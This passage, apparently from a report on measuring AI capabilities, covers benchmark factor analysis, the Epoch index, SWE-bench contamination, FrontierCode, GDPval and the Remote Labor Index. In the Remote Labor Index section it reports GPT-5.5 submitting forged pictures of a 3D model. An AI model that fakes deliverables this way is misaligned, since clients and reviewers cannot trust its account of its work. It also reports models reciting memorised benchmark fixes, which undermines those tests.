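| E | 65 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 62.5 |

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why the columns move together. It writes each score as

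z = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + ε

where z is the model's distance from the test's average, f₁ and f₂ are the model's values on the factors, and ε is whatever is peculiar to that one test. The λs are the test's loadings, which give the strength of its response to each factor.

Two factors reproduce this table exactly. The first, general ability, affects every test equally and has values of −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 for models A to E. The second is +5 for A and E, −5 for B and D, and 0 for C. It adds to the scores on bug repair and office work and subtracts equally from those on algebra and physics. Dropping three of the four tests would lose information, even though the first factor accounts for 91% of the variance. For example, D and E have identical scores in algebra and physics, but E scores 20 points higher on bug repair.

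Real tables contain noise, so the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis, a strict rule, keeps a factor only if it explains more than the corresponding factor in a table of random numbers of the same size. Other rules are more lenient, which is one reason studies disagree. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in 591 models on 12 tests, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models on 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to overly narrow sets of tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests covering most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need a different range of tests.

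Many researchers use principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis. It builds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the total variance as possible, including the noise specific to single tests. Factor analysis counts only the variance that the tests share, so percentages of variance from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### Predicting tasks without a training series

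Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, turned this kind of analysis into a forecasting method. They used about 100 public models from many families, whereas an ordinary scaling law needs a series of models that one developer trained in the same way. They used principal component analysis to reduce the models' benchmark scores to a few capability numbers, then related those numbers to performance on the task they wanted to predict. Their main assumption is that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into these capabilities.

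With this method, several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that the researchers could predict from weaker models. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests without tools, and estimated how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning before answering.

These predictions don't use loss. This avoids one of the main obstacles from the previous section, that losses on different training text aren't comparable, because forecasters can run every model on the same benchmark. But they need benchmark scores for the model in question, or for enough earlier models from its family to estimate how that family's capabilities grow with compute.

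### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) assumes that a single number can describe each model's overall capability. Its data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. It uses chains of overlap to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If some models were tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second one is.

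Epoch AI's index relates a model's capability to its benchmark score with the formula score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model scores 50% when its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D, and the slope α sets how quickly the score changes around that point. The researchers estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared errors. The formula gives the same scores if a constant is added to every C and D, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are reduced to match, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, for which the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

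The estimates can also connect training compute to ability. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, Ho and colleagues fitted C = k·log F + b, where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the recipe. In three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute raised C by about 0.39, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But each family had only four models, and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. The resulting estimates of how fast developers are reducing the compute needed for a given ability ran from no reduction to 50-fold a year.

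A single number for each model's general capability fitted the scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

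Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages because item-level results are often unavailable. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. They also think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet scored well. The index bends upwards in 2024, but their procedure for detecting such accelerations falsely reported one 38% of the time on simulated data that had none.

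The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and scores 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch rescales multiple-choice results so that guessing scores zero, and corrects for known errors in the answer keys. The first version of FrontierMath needed a large correction because 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers turned out to be faulty. Epoch also uses each model's best result across settings.

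Since November 2026, Epoch has estimated the index with a Bayesian model, which gives every capability a range of plausible values. Epoch now sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record at 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Its 24-point lead over GPT-5 is larger than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Lewis's objection about unequal units applies to this comparison.

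Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply when they are near its difficulty, but its scores soon level off for models further above or below.

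Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticizes the new method's treatment of perfect scores. The Bayesian model can't use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. The S-curve relating capability to score is almost flat near the top, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 91%. A small change in the cutoff could therefore shift the ECI estimate of an AI model that has many perfect scores.

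### Size and release date behind the common factor

Newer models are usually larger, use better methods and do better at nearly everything. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly even if the abilities they test are unrelated, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these figures. Its time-horizon data, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 would score higher on almost any test.

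In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied ordinary factor analysis to a large set of public results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. One dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the part of each score that a scaling law predicts from model size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tests, but models that do better than their size predicts on one test still tend to do so on others.

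Kearns argues that both established methods handle model size badly. Factor analysis leaves it out, so a factor labelled "reasoning" may actually measure size. Observational scaling laws include size but leave out measurement error, so their capability estimates reflect the quirks of particular benchmarks. In Kearns's "structured capabilities model", size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with some error. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after adjusting for the number of statistical parameters, and predicted results on held-out tests better than the observational scaling law.

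### Whether economic benchmarks measure something separate

Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that a general index misses. The data came from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model with the same test software. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations on 6 July 2026, and one model can appear several times with different reasoning settings. Zhu kept 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic": GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1, which tests work at the command line; τ³-Banking, which covers banking procedures; and τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

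Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance, the second in two parts:

| Hypothesis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor carries more than 50% of the shared variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| Release date explains at least 30% of that factor | 50.5% | Supported |
| Removing the date trend lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Not met |
| With the date trend removed, economic benchmarks form their own factor | Only one factor passes parallel analysis | Not supported |
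| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Better under linear methods, worse under tree methods | Supported, with a reservation |

The near miss on the third line means little, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, and the drop is 24.1 points when only one configuration per model is included. Zhu had also chosen the 15-point threshold after misreading a result in Kearns's thesis, but kept it and reported the failure.

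On the fourth line, the economic benchmarks separated only when Zhu extracted three factors, more than the rule allowed. All four economic benchmarks then loaded mainly on the same factor, but so did Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises invented answers. These two had higher loadings than two of the economic benchmarks, so the factor, if it is real, isn't purely economic.

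Zhu tested prediction by hiding one benchmark at a time. To predict GDPval, for example, Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five groups and set one aside. Using the other four, Zhu extracted three factors from the remaining 11 benchmarks and fitted a formula to predict GDPval from them. Zhu then applied the formula to the group set aside and compared these predictions with ones based only on the plain average of the 11 benchmarks.

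The average was hard to beat. With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights, it explained 77.1% of the variance in economic scores, while the three factors explained 80.8%. In squared error, measured in units where each benchmark's variance is 1, the gain was 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. Three of the four economic benchmarks improved clearly, and for τ²-Bench the interval included zero. The choice of method changed the answer, however:

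| Method | Gain from several factors |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear) | +0.037 |
| Elastic net (linear) | +0.036 |
| Random forest (trees) | −0.23 |
| Gradient boosting (trees) | −0.18 |

Tree methods predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups, such as those above and below some value of a factor. They need plenty of data, and 96 rows spread over three factors leave few in each group. They also predicted worse than ridge regression when using the average alone, so the linear results deserve more weight. But Zhu's plan hadn't said which method would decide the question, and the result is weaker because it depends on a choice made afterwards. Zhu's evidence for the plan's timing is also limited. File records show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data, but the public deposit came later and the leaderboard was already public.

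The gain also appeared on the other eight benchmarks, where it averaged 0.048 under ridge regression. The table therefore seems to contain more than one dimension, shared by the economic benchmarks and the rest. With only 96 rows, strict factor analysis can miss a weak second dimension that can still improve predictions. The 11 benchmarks used to predict each economic one included the other three, so Zhu couldn't show that academic tests alone would have been enough. Hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have tested this, but Zhu did not do it.

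### From commonsense tests to tasks that need common sense

An average over a dozen benchmarks may predict a score well even if the benchmark with the most relevant name does not. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open models from six families on four popular commonsense benchmarks: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA (social situations) and Physical IQA (everyday objects). They checked whether models that did well on these also did well on eight tasks that require common sense in a richer context, such as working out what a character wrongly believes, recognising sarcasm, or judging whether a sequence of physical actions is possible.

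Better models tend to do better on everything, so the researchers first predicted performance on each task from model size and three control benchmarks on grammar, mathematics and science. They then added the commonsense scores and checked whether this improved predictions for a model family not used to fit the formula.

Commonsense scores consistently improved predictions on false beliefs and physical plausibility. They also helped on presupposition, the unstated assumptions behind a sentence. The benefit on three other tasks depended on the scoring metric, and predictions remained poor on emotions and sarcasm. Social benchmarks weren't especially good at predicting social tasks, nor physical benchmarks at predicting physical ones, so the scores were less specific than the benchmarks' names suggest.

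The study also included a cleaned or reworded version of each of the four benchmarks. All but WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, ranked the models much as the originals did. None of the revised versions substantially improved the predictions, so correcting a benchmark's answer key doesn't necessarily make it a better guide to performance on other tasks.

The study's emotion task has only 31 items, so its standard error is 9 percentage points at a score of 50%, and chance may account for some of the poor prediction. The tasks are also multiple-choice, like the benchmarks, which probably makes them easier to predict than a conversation would be.

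A test that more closely resembles the target might predict it better. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), by Wan and colleagues, introduces EconEvals, a collection that tests models on American work, categorized by task, activity and occupation. As Zhu describes it, the team compared how well its occupation benchmarks and general benchmarks predicted the ranking of ten models on GDPval. The occupation benchmarks did as well or better in most comparisons. With only ten models, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.35 to 0.95, even if the models are independent of each other. Wan and colleagues leave open whether their measures predict employment, wages or productivity.

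### Are specific benchmarks redundant?

If one factor explains most of the variance, a company could save money by looking up a general index instead of running specialised tests. There is evidence for this. Zhu's plain average explained more than three quarters of the variance in economic scores. Ho and colleagues found that their general capability score explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than guessing the average time horizon for every model. Combining many tests cancels some of the noise and flaws in each, so an index can predict a task better than a single test that looks more relevant.

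The average is a less reliable guide when someone has to choose between two good models. In Zhu's data, predictions from the average had a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors for two models are independent and follow a bell curve, the typical error in the predicted difference between them is about 0.67. A prediction that one model will beat the other on an economic benchmark by half a standard deviation would then have them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Some errors are much larger. Even with several factors, Zhu's prediction for a version of Grok 4.3 without reasoning was 1.14 standard deviations below its actual GDPval result.

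The share of variance explained by general ability also depends on which models are in the table. If the table includes both very weak and very strong models, they differ so much in general ability that other differences look small. A buyer who compares only this month's leading models removes most of that variance, so the remaining differences between tasks matter more. Zhu therefore recommends comparing models released at about the same time and reporting benchmarks separately.

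Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one of these remaining differences. In a principal component analysis of its data, the first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark listed. Zhu found 79% with the same method, but Epoch used more varied benchmarks and had to fill in many missing scores. The second component, which barely stood out from noise, was high for models that were good at agent tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. A high score on this component would be a good sign for a company that wants an agent and a bad sign for one that wants a mathematics assistant.

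An index also can't cover a subject that its benchmarks leave out. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to build the cybersecurity index. A regulator worried about hacking could get direct evidence only from specialised tests. Even for subjects it does cover, the general index depends on people continuing to build and run specific benchmarks, so it can justify running fewer of them on each model but can't replace them all.

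### What the correlations leave out

Factor analysis begins by subtracting each benchmark's average, which removes any weakness that all the models share. If every model fails at a task, its scores have no variance and can't load on any factor. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rating how much each test item demands of particular abilities, such as memory or social understanding, and finding the level of demand at which a system starts to fail. The six systems it profiled differed more across abilities than across model families. Such shared gaps matter to an employer, but a ranking of the systems wouldn't reveal them.

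For the same reason, the top model on an index may still not be good enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a trial from November 2026 in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it sets for employees.

High correlations also don't show why benchmarks move together. Epoch's essay on "Claudiness" contrasts two explanations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Published scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional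 at advanced mathematics.

The difference matters when developers train for a particular benchmark. In the invented table at the start of this section, each extra point in algebra goes with about 0.8 points in bug repair. Suppose the developer of model C trains it on problems like those in the algebra test and raises its algebra score from 50 to 65. The old relation predicts a 12-point gain in bug repair. In the deep world some of that gain might appear, but if the training taught only the format of the algebra test, there would be none, even though the model's average would rise by almost 4 points.

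Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates models whose developers optimise for benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates the lead of closed models. Comparing rankings with and without suspect benchmarks may not reveal the problem. In a separate study of AI prices, Zhu dropped the benchmarks flagged for contamination and the model rankings hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the price index built from the scores shifted by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

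A developer could test whether a link between two benchmarks survives training on material aimed at the first. They would train two copies of the same model, add that material to only one copy, and compare both copies on the second benchmark. Public leaderboards list finished models but almost never include such a pair.

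## Benchmarks built from real work

Some benchmarks give a model work that people have already done and judge the result as a customer or colleague would. This is a more direct test of whether the model can do a job than an inference from loss or from an index of other tests. SWE-bench and its successors use repairs to open-source software, GDPval uses tasks from professional occupations, and the Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects. However, each leaves out part of the job, and deciding what counts as acceptable work has been harder than finding tasks to use.

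### Turning a bug report into a test item

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its items from 12 open-source Python projects. Users of these projects describe a fault in a written report called an issue. A developer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. Each item pairs a resolved issue with the pull request that resolved it.

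One of these issues concerned Django, a framework for building websites. Its login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The fix made the function stop early if the username or the password was missing. To turn this into a test item, the builders restore the code to its state before the fix and show the model that code and the text of the issue, but not the fix or the tests.

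According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a model's change to the code, called a patch, has to pass all the hidden tests. These include tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, as well as tests that passed both before and after.

Running the tests takes very few resources, and in principle any patch that works will pass. The tester still has to prevent shortcuts. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that cuts off internet access and deletes all project history after the date of the issue, because that history includes the human fix. Epoch also tells the model in the prompt not to change the tests. When Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits in February 2026, scores for the same models rose significantly.

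A benchmark item leaves out much of a developer's work. Someone has already decided that the bug is worth fixing and written it up. The model can't ask the person who reported it what they meant, and no reviewer sends the patch back with comments.

### What human screening caught and missed

OpenAI had a safety reason for wanting accurate scores, since broken benchmark items could make a model look less capable than it was. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety framework.

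Some SWE-bench items had tests that required unnecessary details, some had descriptions that could be read in several ways, and some failed for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as the version of Python. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 items, with three people judging each one independently, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the items.

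The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the 138 items. One issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, to read Python's type hints. The human fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem using a different function name fails before any test checks what its code does. The tests were too broad in another 18.8%. One item came from a pull request that fixed three faults in a function in the mathematics library SymPy, but the item describes only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

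The 59.4% applies only to the items OpenAI chose because a strong model found them hard. It amounts to about 82 items, or 16% of the 500, which is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch had estimated. Three reviewers may have missed these faults because it is hard to see that a test is too narrow without imagining a different correct solution. The later reviewers could start from items that a capable model kept failing.

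### Models that remember the answer

If none of the 82 flawed items could be solved without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most about 84%. Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to DataNorth AI's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If that score covers all 500 items, the model failed 25, so it must have solved at least 57 of the 82. OpenAI called the flawed items "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable, and the model may have guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code. It may also have seen the answers in training.

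OpenAI found signs of this in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one item require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check for it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every item, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for the Django login fault from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from inside another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only an item's identification number, reproduced details of the task and the line numbers of the change. Because GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed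 too much.

This is strong evidence that models from all three companies had seen some of the items. OpenAI reported that models were more likely to solve items they had seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this adds to a score. It concluded that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvement, which is therefore most convincing near the top of the scale. A model that scores 80% is still very probably better at repairing software than one that scores 30%.

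OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a later test built in a similar way. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. Pro is also becoming saturated. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports a score of 80.3% for Fable 5, compared with 69.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

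### Patches that work but that nobody would merge

Even a perfect set of tests would check only what the code does. Maintainers also care whether the code will stay readable, follows the project's conventions, and avoids changes to unrelated files. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites experiments by METR in which models with high scores on the older benchmarks often produced patches that human maintainers would not accept.

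Tests can pass patches that maintainers would reject and fail patches that they would merge. Suppose a model writes 100 patches and 70 pass. Maintainers would merge 40 of those 70, plus 6 patches that failed because the tests were too narrow. The benchmark score is 70%, but the merge rate is 46%. Fixing the narrow tests would raise the score to 76% without changing the merge rate, so better tests can widen the gap.

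Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, made FrontierCode to try to measure the merge rate itself. More than 20 developers wrote the items from 36 projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each item. The first version had 150 items, so building it took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's working time.

Each item has a list of criteria, and different kinds of grader check them:

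| Question | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests |
| Does the rest of the project still work, and does the code pass its style checks? | The project's own commands |
| Do the model's own tests detect the fault? | The grader runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the patch stay within the task? | Limits on files and changed lines, sometimes with a language model's judgement |
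| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | A language model compares it with a written criterion |

For tasks with many valid solutions, a language model may also adjust the hidden tests to fit the patch before they run. On the pyreverse item, the grading model could have replaced `get_annotation` with whatever name the tested model had chosen. This removes a common cause of unfair failures, but a mistake by the grading model can change the result of a test that used to be mechanical.

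The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker, meaning that a patch which fails it can't be merged, or as a matter of quality. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 otherwise, then

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ if the patch meets every blocker, and 0 if it fails any

A mergeable patch can score less than 100%, so the share of mergeable patches is at least as high as the average score.

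### One request, from prompt to grade

One FrontierCode item comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The maintainer asks for a single helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, even if the user hasn't asked for detailed output. The model must write the helper and use it for every warning in the project. Attached guidelines explain how to format the code and where to add tests.

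The request names the helper, so hidden tests can fairly rely on that name. The model has to find all the warnings itself, including those that span several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled multi-line warnings by calling `LOG_WARNING()` for the first line and printing the remaining lines directly to standard error. A user would see the same message as with a correct patch.

One of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the helper. If the maintainers later changed the helper to write warnings to a file, Opus 4.8's patch would send only the first line of each long warning there. Suppose the blockers carry 70 of 100 points and the other criteria carry 30. A patch that fails only a style criterion worth 10 points scores 90%. Opus 4.8's patch fails a blocker, so it scores zero, the same as a patch that doesn't run.

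The blocker is reasonable, because a project full of such shortcuts becomes hard to change. But a human contributor would get a one-line comment from a reviewer and fix the problem in minutes. FrontierCode doesn't let models revise their work after review, so its score measures how often a model gets the work right unaided and is a poor measure of how much time the model's nearly correct solutions would save.

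The standard for each item also comes mainly from one maintainer, and another might set a different one. To make the criteria more reliable, each item's author tries to cheat them with a bad patch, writes a valid patch that differs from the reference solution, and produces four patches meant to earn different scores. Two more people then review the item. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but in one place they use the figure for wrong patches that the grader accepts and in another for all grading errors, so it is unclear exactly what improved.

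### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark on 27 October 2026. Compared with version 1.1, it draws on 55% more projects, has 43% more blockers, and requires changes to 67% more files on average. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, the request may describe a fault in one part of the code when a related part has the same fault, and a thorough model fixes both.

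| Model | Version 1.1 | Points lost | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models was 11 points on the old version and is 28 on the new one. The most informative row is the one for SWE-2, Cognition's own model. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published when Cognition released the model in September, emphasised that it came within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1. Seven weeks later, on the new version, it fell from third place to sixth among the eight. Cognition has a conflict of interest in grading its own product, but this result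 suggests that it didn't design the new version to flatter its model.

Two weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score so far. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares this with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The comparison isn't quite even, because Fable ran at its second-highest reasoning-effort setting and Carbon at a medium one.

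Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum effort setting than at the setting just below. It cost an average of $44.70 per task at the maximum, compared with $6.72 at "High". Testing it on 100 tasks with five attempts at each would therefore cost about $22,400 at the maximum and $3,400 at "High". Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable, but matching Fable's score at "High" cost $12.82 per task.

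### GDPval: a professional's work beside a model's

A program can check much of the work done in software, but nobody can write a hidden test for a good legal memo or sales presentation. OpenAI built GDPval for work of this kind, using tasks that professionals wrote from their own fields. Each task consists of a request, any files needed to carry it out, and a human expert's finished product.

Another professional from the same occupation reads the request and compares the expert's work with a model's, without knowing which is which. The grader then picks the better one or calls a tie. If ties count in the model's favour, a model that wins 35 comparisons out of 100, ties 13 and loses 52 scores 48%, although the graders preferred the expert's work more often than the model's.

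Professionals don't always agree about quality, so individual verdicts are noisy, and a comparison of two models needs many of them.

OpenAI presents GDPval as one answer to the problems with SWE-bench Verified, because experts wrote the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge the work as a whole. OpenAI concedes that this takes a lot of resources. The tasks also leave out much of professional work. GDPval requests arrive complete, but an accountant usually has to find out what the client really needs, track down missing papers and deal with the client's reaction.

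Recent comparisons often use GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is still ahead of the larger Fable 5.2 on this test and on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work in which a judge compares finished products. The lead on AA-Briefcase is small. Franzen gives ratings of 1,800 and 1,785, and on the usual Elo scale a 15-point gap means the judge should prefer Opus about 52% of the time. Fable more often met the written requirements of the same tasks, so the product a judge prefers isn't always the one that does everything the client asked for.

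Such ratings also can't show whether either model is good enough. If two models both produce a poor presentation, one of them still wins the comparison.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole commissions

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a client would pay for an AI's work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by freelancers on the website Upwork. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July 2026 results, lists work such as 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio production and web applications, across 23 fields. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. They were worth over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each.

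The model receives the client's brief and files and must deliver everything the client ordered, in the right formats. A human reviewer compares the result with the freelancer's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that meet this standard.

| Date | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
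| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The rise reflects better scaffolds as well as better models. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and requested revisions until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the others $50, mainly because Fable's tokens cost more. A full run therefore costs up to $36,000 for Fable and $12,000 for each of the others, excluding reviewers' pay.

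American export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 of 240 projects. Its score of 16.1% is based on 35 accepted projects, and it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22. Chance adds more uncertainty than the missing projects do, since the 95% interval for 35 out of 218 runs from about 12% to 22%.

Human reviewers are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with AI judges that it had calibrated on older models. The judges put the models in roughly the right order, but they overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5 and GPT-5.5 by nearly 3, so both would have appeared to complete around a fifth of the projects. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted forged pictures of a 3D model. A reviewer could detect the forgery only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape. An AI judge that can't use the professional software well will miss the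 same things as the AI that did the work.

The index leaves out finding clients, agreeing on a price and revising work after the client has seen a draft. Real freelancers get feedback on their drafts, so a round of revision might have made some of the rejected projects acceptable.

### Why the two tests give such different pictures

Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, but Mowshowitz singles out the Remote Labor Index as a benchmark where Fable made a large gain. The two results are compatible.

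Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models produce well, while many Remote Labor Index projects end in a film, a building plan or a 3D object, which require the agent to operate specialised software and notice when the result looks wrong. 新智元 reports that in programming, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but that this pattern did not hold on the Remote Labor Index.

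A complete project also gives the model more chances to fail. If a project has ten independent parts and the model does each one acceptably 85% of the time, only about 20% of its projects will be acceptable throughout.

The graders also answer different questions. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two products, so a model can win because the expert's version was mediocre. A reviewer on the index also sees the professional's work, but decides whether the client would accept the model's version. A beautiful video with the wrong company name at the end might do well in a comparison but would fail on the index.

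This difference can change the ranking of models. If Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 can both already do most of the office tasks, extra ability has little effect on the verdict, which depends on presentation instead. On projects that no model could previously complete, extra ability can turn a failure into a success. The office tasks are therefore a better guide for a company that wants routine reports, and the harder projects for one that wants to hand over whole design projects.

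Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work show the same gap between partial credit and acceptance. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that all six models in the November trial fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. A manager who has to find and redo the missing third of a task may save little time, or none if finding it takes as long as doing the work.

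### Expense and ageing

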